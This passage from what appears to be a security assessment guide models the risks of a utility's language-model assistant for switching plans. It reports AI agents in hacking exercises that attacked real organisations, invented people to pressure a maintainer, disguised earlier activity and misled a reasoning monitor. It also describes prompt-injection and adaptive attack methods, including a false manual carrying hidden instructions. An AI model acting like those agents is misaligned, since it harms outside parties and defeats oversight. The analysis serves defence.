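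AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, there were 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

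Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times. The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so nine in 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this.

Anthropic has described four incidents involving its own models, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

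The invented assistant would work under very different conditions from the agents in these tests. Those agents were told to hack something, and the developers' usual filters against hacking were off. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty task description implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Version 2 has to file an outage request, which is usually possible, and it has no reason to reach the open internet.

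Some of the behaviour could still carry over. If the work-management system rejects a request because it overlaps with another outage, a persistent agent might keep changing the dates until the system accepts it, when it should tell the engineer. A planner would then see a valid entry for a job that nobody wants on that day. This wouldn't look like a cyberattack, and a utility might take far longer than AISI's one hour to contain it.

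The operator also cannot assume that a newer model will be safer in every respect. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *Blog* reports that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither result covers outage requests.

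### Is the agent a threat or a failure mode?

The case for calling the agent a threat rests on how it responds to obstacles. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its harmful code. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the targets were simulated. An operator that takes this view will treat the agent like a clever contractor it has never vetted, giving the agent few permissions, monitoring it with tools it can't influence, and keeping a way to cut off its account. AISI draws the same lesson for its own tests, writing that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

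This behaviour could be called a failure mode, in which the system stops doing what people require of it. Nobody has shown that the agents had any goal beyond finishing the task. Anthropic found no other goals in its incidents and doubts that such behaviour would arise in ordinary use. The incidents also involved engineering mistakes, such as the open connection and instructions that didn't say which systems were in scope. When Anthropic re-ran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. This points to different controls: a precise statement of what the agent may access, tasks it can complete, an accepted way for it to give up, and new tests whenever the model changes.

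Better instructions may not be enough. Anthropic first called its incidents closer to operational failures, but withdrew that description after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

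For the invented operator, the choice matters most when it estimates how well its safeguards work together. Suppose version 2 can only file a request if an approval field contains an engineer's name, and a second check rejects dates that clash with other work. A hazard analysis might multiply the two failure rates, but the result is worthless if the agent can fill in the approval field itself and keep trying new dates, because the same persistence defeats both checks. The operator should therefore treat the agent as a threat wherever it can alter a control or get past it through repeated attempts, and as a source of ordinary failures elsewhere. For example, an error rate and a second reader are enough to deal with mistyped finishing times, but the approval field must be stored where the agent can't write to it.

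This problem is much smaller in version 1, which has no tools. Its text can still mislead an engineer, but it can't file anything, try again or use another person's account. The operator loses that protection when it moves to version 2, even if the underlying model stays the same.

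## Attack surface: where the system can be influenced or leak information

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider or insider can influence it or take information from it. Version 1 has such points even without tools, because it reads text that other people wrote and sends text to a computer the operator doesn't own. Security engineers usually draw the system before listing these points, because people who list them from memory tend to forget some.

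### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows the people, programs and data stores in a system, with an arrow for each exchange of data. In the invented assistant, contractors upload manuals through a portal into the document store, which also holds the operator's procedures and equipment records. A switching engineer describes a job on a web page. The application behind the page searches the store, adds the best-matching passages and the operator's standing instructions to the engineer's request, and sends everything over the internet to the cloud provider. The model's draft comes back the same way, and the application shows it to the engineer and saves a copy in a log. In version 2, the application can also file an outage request in the work-management system when the model's output calls for one.

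The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parts that the operator trusts to different degrees. Version 1 has one between the contractors and the store, one between the engineer's browser and the application, and one between the application and the provider. Version 2 adds another in front of the work-management system. At each crossing, the analyst asks six questions, whose initials spell STRIDE. This is how they might apply to the contractors' portal:

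| Question | At the portal |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: could someone pose as somebody else? | An intruder logs in with a contractor's stolen password |
| Tampering: could someone alter data? | The intruder replaces a manual that staff have already checked |
| Repudiation: could someone deny what they did? | Six people at the contractor share one account, so nobody can show who uploaded a file |
| Information disclosure: could someone see what they shouldn't? | A contractor opens diagrams of substations where it has no work |
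| Denial of service: could someone stop the system working? | A flood of huge files keeps new manuals out of the store |
| Elevation of privilege: could someone gain powers they shouldn't have? | A sentence in a manual makes version 2 file an outage request, which no contractor may do |

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built on a similar analysis of a healthcare assistant. They mapped threats onto eight security boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack route.

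The last row of the table is easy to miss because an analyst would normally label the arrow from the store to the model "passages" and think of passages as inert. It would be safer to label every arrow into a language model "may contain instructions".

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Websites had a related problem for years. Many keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pasted a visitor's words straight into a command, the visitor could type SQL and the database would run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command with gaps in it and supplying the visitor's words separately. The database then treats whatever fills a gap as a value, even if it looks like a command.

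A language model receives instructions and reference material in a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. The operator can label a manual as information only, but the label is part of the same stream, and the model may not give it priority.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. The article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the likelihood and damage of an attack instead. If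 a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

Filters still help, as does training a model to give the operator's instructions priority. But a filter that blocks known phrases fails when an attacker rewords them, and David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. An operator also has to retest a model's resistance whenever the provider updates the model, whereas a correctly repaired database query stays repaired until someone rewrites it.

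### What reaches the model

User input is the easiest part to control because only the operator's engineers can log in, but they will paste in text written by outsiders. If an engineer copies a contractor's email into the job description, the text reaches the model without passing through the document store, so a check on uploaded files would miss it.

The operator's standing instructions are another input to the model, and they are hard to keep secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually revealed every secret they were given, with their default safety settings on. The operator should therefore never put a password in the instructions, and should assume that an attacker may learn how the model has been told to treat documents.

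Version 1 is most exposed through the documents it retrieves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes people who can send prompts from people who control content that a system may later retrieve. At the invented operator, only the switching engineers can send prompts, but every contractor with a portal account, and anyone who has stolen a contractor's password, controls retrievable content.

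A manual can mislead the assistant with a false statement, such as the missing disconnector. It can also contain instructions to the model, perhaps in text that a human reader wouldn't see. An attacker could also write a document that matches so many searches that it crowds the genuine manual out of the results. Retrieval can leak information too. If the application searches with an account that can open every document, an engineer cleared for one region may receive passages about another.

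Many of the risks at the provider are conventional. Anyone who steals the application's access key can use the operator's account, and a software fault can expose one customer's data to another. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, mentions a case in which ChatGPT leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details because of problems in its open-source components. Someone could also have tampered with the model before the operator rented it, which is a supply-chain risk.

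CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially ones hosted by outside parties. The hypothetical assistant can't fully follow this advice because it needs the manuals to be useful. The operator could send the model only the passages needed for each job. It could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that might make the assistant more vulnerable to prompt injection, since open-weight models have done badly in recent tests of such attacks.

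Some assistants store notes from one conversation for use in the next. Neither version of the invented assistant needs this memory. If a supplier's update switched it on, a bad manual could keep affecting plans after staff deleted it, because the assistant's notes on the manual would remain.

### What leaves the model, and what stays behind

In version 2, the model's output can reach the work-management system, and the possible damage depends on the permissions of the application's account there. The assistant only needs to create new requests, but if the account can also edit and cancel any request, so can anyone whose injection succeeds.

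The work-management system also returns text to the model. When it rejects a request that clashes with another job, the rejection may quote that job's notes, which puts a field worker's comment into the model's input. The operator's scope lists the same data sources for both versions, but the diagram shows one more for version 2.

Drafts can leak information as well as mislead. If the web page that displays a draft automatically loads images, the draft could include an image address containing text from the operator's documents, and whoever runs the server at that address could read it. Showing drafts as plain text prevents this.

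An engineer may also see no sign that anything went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no clue in its final reply. Thousands of attempts succeeded. The assistant's own account of what it did is therefore poor evidence, and the application should use its own records to show the engineer which files the assistant retrieved and which requests it filed.

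Those records belong in the log. David C recommends logging enough to recognise an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. He also recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. For version 2, the log also has to separate what an engineer filed from what the assistant filed. A complete log is in effect a second copy of the operator's manuals, already sorted by job, so it needs at least as much protection as the document store.

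CISA and its partners prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment inventories, schematics and descriptions of operating sequences, which they describe as having "enduring value". A company can't rearrange a substation after its drawings are stolen the way it can change a stolen password, so a thief could keep the drawings for years and use them when relations between two countries deteriorate. Measurements such as voltages and temperatures go out of date much faster, although a long series of them can reveal patterns of activity.

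If the operator fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own documents, some of their content could remain in the model in statistical form, even if the data was otherwise short-lived. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that models are most likely to reproduce sequences that are rare or that appear repeatedly in the training data. An equipment identifier could be both, since it is rare in ordinary language and may appear in hundreds of the operator's files.

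A document store can check who is asking before it releases a file, but a fine-tuned model has no comparable check on what it has learned. Documents are also harder to remove from a model. If staff delete an altered manual from the store, the next search won't find it, but a model trained on the manual may keep repeating the error until somebody retrains or replaces it. Assessors who report "poisoning", the usual word for planting harmful data, therefore need to specify what the attacker poisoned.

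Retrieval is therefore the better choice for the invented operator. The operator should also require the provider, by contract, not to train on its requests. Otherwise, the manuals could end up in a model even though the operator never trained one.

### One path from three kinds of attack

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort threats into conventional cyberattacks, such as stealing a password; attacks on the learned model, which exploit how it learned or how it computes its answers; and conversational attacks, such as prompt injection, which work through language. A company might well assign these to its network team, its data scientists and the owners of the application, respectively, in which case nobody would be looking at an attack that combines all three.

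Such an attack on the invented assistant could begin with a contractor's stolen password. The intruder uploads a false manual, worded so that the store's search software, itself a learned model, ranks it above the genuine one for a particular bay. The manual includes an instruction for the language model not to show the source or revision of any step. The engineer then receives a tidy plan that omits a disconnector and gives no indication of which document it came from.

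The operator can interrupt this attack at several points. A second login factor makes the stolen password less useful. A named employee can approve each file before it becomes searchable. The application can attach the source and revision to each retrieved passage and show them beside the draft, so that nothing in a manual can remove them. The last change is probably the cheapest, and it would also reveal a manual that is out of date but has not been tampered with.

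In their healthcare case, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that attack paths often pass through a few shared points, where one defence can interrupt several of them. They modelled the attacks rather than testing them on a running system, so an operator has to find the shared points in its own system. For the invented assistant, a good candidate is the step that makes uploaded files searchable, because false facts and hidden instructions in uploaded manuals both have to pass through it. A defence there would miss an email that an engineer pastes into the request.

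### How often prompt injection works

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only with old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or users trying to break a model's safety rules. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. One defence marks which text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

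The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Measured success rates also depend on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, the average success rate was 19.6 percent when a language model judged the results and 15.4 percent under fixed rules.

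Some newer models have done much better. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of attack, not a forecast of how often real ones will succeed.

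*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of attacks reused from that competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This low rate may not mean that developers have nearly solved the problem, because the same Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios, such as booking a tutor, and planted text meant to make the model use an unrelated tool.

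When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target resisted in 87 of the 100 scenarios if the attacker had 150 tries at each, and in 66 if it had up to 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted in only one to five scenarios with 150 tries. Argon had resisted in all 100 when the attackers were weaker Gemini Flash models. A good result this year may therefore be weak evidence of security next year, when attackers will have better models, even if the target hasn't changed.

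Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini defences that work outside the model and chose mostly harmless goals for the attacks, so a model's training to avoid harm gave it little protection. In a separate test with the outside defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The scenarios and the attacking model also differed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much the defences helped.

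These figures can't be compared directly. The competition's rates are the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while Kurakin and colleagues count scenarios in which at least one of many attempts did. None of the figures gives the probability that a false manual will lead the system to leave a disconnector out of a plan. Also, most of the tests measure whether an agent takes an action, and version 1 can't take any.

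An adaptive attacker also needs feedback. Someone who uploads a manual to the invented operator's portal never sees the resulting draft, so they can't easily refine the attack there. But they could rent the same model from the same provider and practise on a copy of the set-up, so the operator shouldn't count on them getting only one try. The copy would be more realistic if they had already obtained the standing instructions.

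*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* covered nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The most encouraging result came from a filter outside the model, in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when the application knows what to look for, such as a particular password. A switching plan that omits a disconnector contains no suspicious text to find, so the nearest equivalent is software that compares each step of the plan with a current model of the network.

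### Checking the diagram against OWASP's lists

Once the diagram is finished, the analyst can check it against a published list for anything overlooked. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released the third version of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third time, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). There may be few recorded incidents because attackers still find stolen passwords easier to use, or because victims don't notice the attacks. The second explanation is plausible given how well attacks in the competition were concealed.

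SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The other seven entries are the supply chain, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical codes that search software uses to compare texts, and improper output handling. Most of these have an obvious place on the invented operator's diagram. For example, hidden context exposure covers the standing instructions, and improper output handling covers the picture address in a draft. Unbounded consumption is easier to overlook because it doesn't require a break-in. A burst of very long requests could use up the assistant's budget or slow it down.

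OWASP has a separate list of risks for agents, which fits version 2 better. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes its first entries, which include agents that have had their goals redirected by an attacker, misuse legitimate tools, or leak or extend the access they have inherited. Microsoft, which helped with the list, says that agent failures differ from ordinary language-model risks because they are rarely "bad output" and are instead bad outcomes. For example, a false finishing time in a draft becomes a bad outcome once version 2 has filed it and the planners have rearranged other work around it.

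As with MITRE's catalogues, an assessor who works only from the lists might record "misinformation" without tracing the false step to the crew.

### Designs that limit the damage

If the operator can't rely on the model to refuse every malicious instruction, it has to limit what the model can reach.

For data from industrial equipment, CISA and its partners encourage a push-based architecture, in which the operational technology (OT) network sends data out and the AI system has no persistent access back in. If engineers later wanted the hypothetical assistant to know which breakers are open, a server inside the OT network could copy the breaker positions to a database in the business network once a minute. The assistant would read that copy, and an attacker who took over the assistant would have no connection back to the controls.

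That arrangement protects the equipment from commands, but it doesn't keep the copied data secret, and the copy may be a minute old when somebody relies on it. It doesn't stop influence through an approved plan either. The operator would also need to check how its suppliers update and maintain their products. CISA and its partners warn that AI can introduce new attack paths exposed to the internet, and some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work.

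Least privilege means giving each part only the access it needs. For each job, the application could search only the documents for the relevant substation. In version 2, its account could create outage requests but not edit or cancel them. This limits what an attacker gains, but permitted actions can still do harm. For example, the account could still create a request with the wrong finishing time. Narrow access can also make the answers worse. If the diagram showing a bay's second feed is filed under the neighbouring substation, an assistant that can't open that folder may leave out the same disconnector that an attacker would have removed.

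A stricter approach separates reading untrusted text from the power to act. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Contractors can't file outage requests, so a model that has just read a contractor's manual shouldn't be able to file one either. Version 2 breaks this rule whenever it reads a contractor's manual and files an outage request in the same task.

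The operator could fix this by dividing the task. The model that reads the manuals would fill in a form with fixed fields, choosing the line from a list and giving the start and finish as dates and times. Ordinary software would check the form and file the request. The software should not pass on any free text, because it could carry an instruction to another model or mislead the planner. The form would stop an injected instruction to cancel another crew's outage, because it has no field for cancellations. It wouldn't stop a plausible but false time, so somebody who knows the job still has to check the request.

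### The two versions compared

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that reaches the model | Documents, records and whatever engineers paste | The same, plus replies from the work-management system |
| What a successful injection can do | Falsify a draft or hide where a step came from | The same, plus file false outage requests |
| Who might catch it | The engineer, then control-room staff and the crew | The same for plans; for requests, a planner who notices |
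| Where information can leak | The provider, drafts and logs | The same, plus requests that other departments can read |
| Access worth stealing | The provider key and an account that reads the store | The same, plus an account that writes to the work-management system |

For confidentiality, version 2 is roughly what it appears to be in the table, version 1 with a few additions. Version 1 can already access most of the information that could leak, so an operator that postpones version 2 still has to protect the store, the logs and the connection to the provider.

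The two versions differ more in how an attacker can influence them. To do harm through version 1, an attacker has to produce a plan that an engineer believes. In version 2, a false request takes effect without anyone having to believe it. It may then make a false plan more believable, because the engineer can see that planners have already booked the outage.

The operator could keep much of version 2's convenience by letting the assistant prepare each request and having an engineer submit it. The assistant would then not need write access to the work-management system. If the operator files one request for each of its 4,000 plans a year and an engineer spends 30 seconds checking the line, dates and times, the checks take about 33 hours a year. Full automation would have to save more than those 33 hours are worth to justify giving the assistant write access.

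## Dependencies: what the system and its users come to rely on

A dependency is anything outside the assessed system that the system or its users need to work safely. For example, having an engineer submit every outage request is a safeguard only while the operator still has engineers who can judge the requests and open the records they need. The hypothetical assistant has four kinds of dependency, and an assessor can test each with a question.

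| Dependency | What it covers for the assistant | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Continued service | The model provider, the cloud that hosts the application, the login service, the internet connection | If this stopped at noon today, what would staff be unable to do by Friday? |
| Unchanged behaviour | The model version and the provider's filters around it | How would anyone here find out that the model had changed? |
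| Integrity of components | Software packages, model files, vendor products with AI built in | If a component turned out to be compromised, could we say by tomorrow whether we run it? |
| Human skill | Engineers who can write a switching plan without the assistant | Who last wrote one by hand, when, and was it right? |

### Suppliers that stop a service

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic announced the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would turn off both models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on June 30,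 and access returned on July 1, after about 18 days.

The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Customers had no warning of the dispute and no say in it.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator using an older one would have noticed nothing. Few utilities would have moved an engineering tool to a model that was three days old. But the case shows that renting the same model through two cloud companies is not a reliable backup, because the order applied to the model regardless of which company delivered it. When Anthropic set a date for restoring its own service, it promised customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that access would return as quickly as possible.

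A service can also end because of a dispute between two other companies. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. According to Shah and Kalia of Reuters, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control at Cursor.

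An operator that buys its assistant from a software company that rents the model is, like Cursor's users, not a party to the most important contract, the one between that company and the model provider. Having its own account with the provider could help. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own access keys.

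None of these announcements mentions a utility that lost a service, but they matter to utilities because a handful of companies supply the leading models. If an operator, its neighbours and their contractors all rent the same model, a single order would cut them all off at once and leave them all looking for the same substitute.

### Models that change or retire

Providers also retire models on a schedule. On August 31, 2026, after a month's notice in its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding tool, for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. The model stayed available through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach it. If an engineer at the invented operator tested instructions in one product while the assistant ran through the other, the tests and the assistant could have ended up using different models. OpenAI told customers to update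 default settings, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks, and many companies would struggle to list all of those.

Providers also retire API models. A provider may offer a fixed version, with a date in its name, so that customers can keep using exactly what they tested, but this only postpones a change. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that passes on an email from the company, lists several such versions with a shutdown date of July 23, 2026. One of them, a search model, is dated March 11, 2025, about 16 months before its shutdown. Substation equipment, by comparison, can stay in service for decades.

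Notice periods vary. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on June 3, 2026, that it would shut down Agent Builder, a product for building AI agents, on November 30. That gave users 180 days' notice, six times what the Codex users got.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 came back in July, it had a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notification. The filter concerns cybersecurity, so it may never flag a switching plan. If it did, the assistant's application would receive the notification, and the engineer would see it only if somebody had programmed the application to display it.

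Providers don't always notify users of changes. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over limits it hadn't disclosed.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define what a customer should be able to expect. Let M* be the model in the contract and S whatever actually answers. For every request x that the customer sends,

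D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε.

Here D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and ε is a small tolerance. The definition compares distributions because answers vary between runs, so one new answer doesn't prove that anything has changed. Zhou and colleagues add a second condition, that the provider bills honestly for what it served.

The operator can't check this directly because it has no copy of M* to compare with. It can save the drafts from its original tests, send the same jobs again every week and count the errors. This catches large changes but can miss small ones. If the share of drafts with a missing step rose from 2 percent to 4 percent, 100 jobs a week would produce four bad drafts on average instead of two, a difference that often occurs by chance. The operator would need roughly 1,100 jobs before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting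 it.

Technical defences against the provider don't help much yet. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones that protect against it. A customer who buys through a reseller usually can't verify which model is answering. For now, the operator has to rely on its contract and its own weekly test.

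### Tampered components

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running AI models, needed a package of the same name, which its developers kept on their own server. Python's standard installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI. Anyone who used the installer to get PyTorch's daily test version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the malicious package, which collected files and login keys from the computer and sent them to an outside server. The PyTorch team disclosed the attack on December 31. The stable version was unaffected.

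Nobody had to break into PyTorch itself. An operator that rents its language model may still run software like PyTorch for its document search, and a key stolen from the computer running it could give an attacker access to the document store.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product. With one, the operator could have answered the test question about torchtriton in minutes. But a list of names alone would have looked normal, since PyTorch was supposed to contain a package called torchtriton. The SBOM also has to record where each file came from and its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint proves only that the operator has the file the vendor listed, and the fingerprints will still match if the vendor built its product from a compromised file.

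CISA and its partners say that an SBOM for AI needs the same minimum elements as any other. They also want vendors to explain how AI is embedded in a product, where its models come from and where they run. They point to a G7 working group that has discussed extra entries for AI systems. For the invented assistant, useful entries would be the exact model version, the company that hosts it, and the model behind the document search. The operator holds the search model and can take a fingerprint of it, but must rely on what the provider says about the rented language model.

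### Terms to ask of vendors

Advance notice of changes is probably the most valuable contract term. It should cover new model versions and new filters, and give the operator at least enough time to test a replacement. If testing takes four months, 76 days' notice leaves a gap of about six weeks. CISA and its partners also make the less common suggestion that vendors tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices wouldn't cover a model that sometimes drops a step from a list, because that isn't a software flaw.

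If the seller rents the model from another company, the contract should require the seller to pass on every notice it receives. The contract should also specify what happens if either company changes ownership.

A promise not to train on the operator's requests isn't enough to protect its data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An operator that switched to the model would have left a month's worth of passages from its manuals with the provider, even if nobody trained on them. The agencies want the data policy to specify where data is stored, which routes it travels and how it is encrypted. They also warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders, and the Fable case shows that the customer can be the foreign party.

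The operator, not the vendor, should control when AI features are on. The operator should ask for a demonstration with those features off to check that the equipment keeps its ordinary alarms, because an operator who would lose them can't practically turn the AI off. The operator should also be able to stop version 2 of the assistant from filing outage requests while still letting it draft them.

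A single utility may be unable to persuade a large provider to change its standard terms. If the provider refuses, the assessor should record the refusal as a finding, and the operator can rely less on the product or buy another. Contracts also have limits. Anthropic, for example, had to obey the government's order whatever it had promised its customers.

### Adding up the outages

Suppose the assistant needs four services at the same time. The model is available 99.5 percent of the time. The cloud that hosts the application, the login service and the internet connection each manage 99.9 percent. (The figures are invented.) If the services fail independently, the assistant's availability is

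0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.992,

or 99.2 percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the outages add up to about 70 hours. The model alone accounts for 44 of them.

Services don't fail independently, since one storm can cut the power, the internet connection and the mobile network. For given availability figures, overlapping failures reduce total yearly downtime, because an hour in which two services are down counts only once. If every other outage fell within one of the model's own outages, the total would be 44 hours. Assuming independence also gives wrong results for the timing of outages and the value of backups.

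The invented operator writes 4,000 plans a year, or about 11 a day. If 70 hours of outage are spread evenly through the year, they affect about 32 plans. If a storm instead disables the assistant for three days (72 hours) while crews are repairing lines and need 40 plans a day, the outage affects 120 plans.

Backups are much less reliable than they appear if they depend on the same services as the main system. If the operator adds a second model from another provider, also available 99.5 percent of the time, and the two fail independently, both will be down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or 13 minutes. But if the assistant reaches both through the same internet connection, the connection alone will make them unavailable for nearly nine hours. An attacker who knows this will target the connection. Engineers can also fall back on writing plans by hand, but not if they need the same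 login service to open the procedures and that service is down.

The 99.5 percent figure will usually come from the supplier's record of technical faults. Fable 5's suspension lasted about 430 hours, six times the assistant's yearly total, and nobody could have predicted it from a record of past faults.

### Operating alone for weeks or months

In May 2026, CISA launched its part of CI Fortify, an international initiative to prepare infrastructure operators for a geopolitical crisis. According to the planning assumption quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, operators should expect that in a conflict telecommunications, the internet, vendors and service providers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the OT network. Operators should be able to isolate vital systems and keep working safely "for weeks to months". CISA modelled its advice on the Australian Signals Directorate's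 *CI Fortify* (2025), which sets a target of three months.

A newer guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), describes how a fictional transmission company might isolate itself in five steps. The company first stops remote workers from reaching the OT network, then stops remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts all connections between OT and other networks. Then it drops the less important links to other companies' OT, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

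The invented assistant would keep working through the first two steps because it has no connection to OT. After the third, it could still draft plans if the business network had internet access, but somebody would have to carry each plan to the control room on paper. Under CISA's assumption, the internet or the provider may be unavailable by then. The assistant therefore fails the test, which is tolerable because the electricity supply doesn't depend on it.

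A crisis may call for more switching plans than usual, because crews have to isolate damaged equipment before they can repair it. Engineers writing these plans by hand will need the procedures and up-to-date diagrams. If these exist only in the document store on the business network, the engineers will lose access to them at the third step. The Australian Signals Directorate lists document management and login services among the systems that OT and office networks tend to share, and tells operators to build separate ones inside OT. For the invented operator, a checked copy of the procedures within the control network, plus a paper set, would do more good than a second AI provider. The Directorate also advises testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one or two may not reveal every dependency.

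The operator also needs enough people to work without the assistant. Suppose writing a plan by hand takes two hours, working from the assistant's draft takes one, and the operator has halved its team to match. In twelve weeks it would normally need about 920 plans. Without the assistant, the smaller team can write 460. Postponing routine maintenance may close the gap, but only if no more than 460 of the jobs are urgent. The operator can't count on hiring contractors for the rest because, as the Directorate points out, operators will be competing for the same outside help in a crisis.

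JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, writing in POWER, claims that most utilities are less isolated than they assume. He gives no figures and his employer sells security services, but an operator can check how isolated it is by disconnecting its systems in a planned exercise.

### Local or cloud hosting

The operator could avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. No supplier could retire or quietly alter a model file the operator already had, and the manuals would stay in the building. Zhou and colleagues say that private deployments, in which the customer controls or audits the environment where the model runs, are common in finance, healthcare and government.

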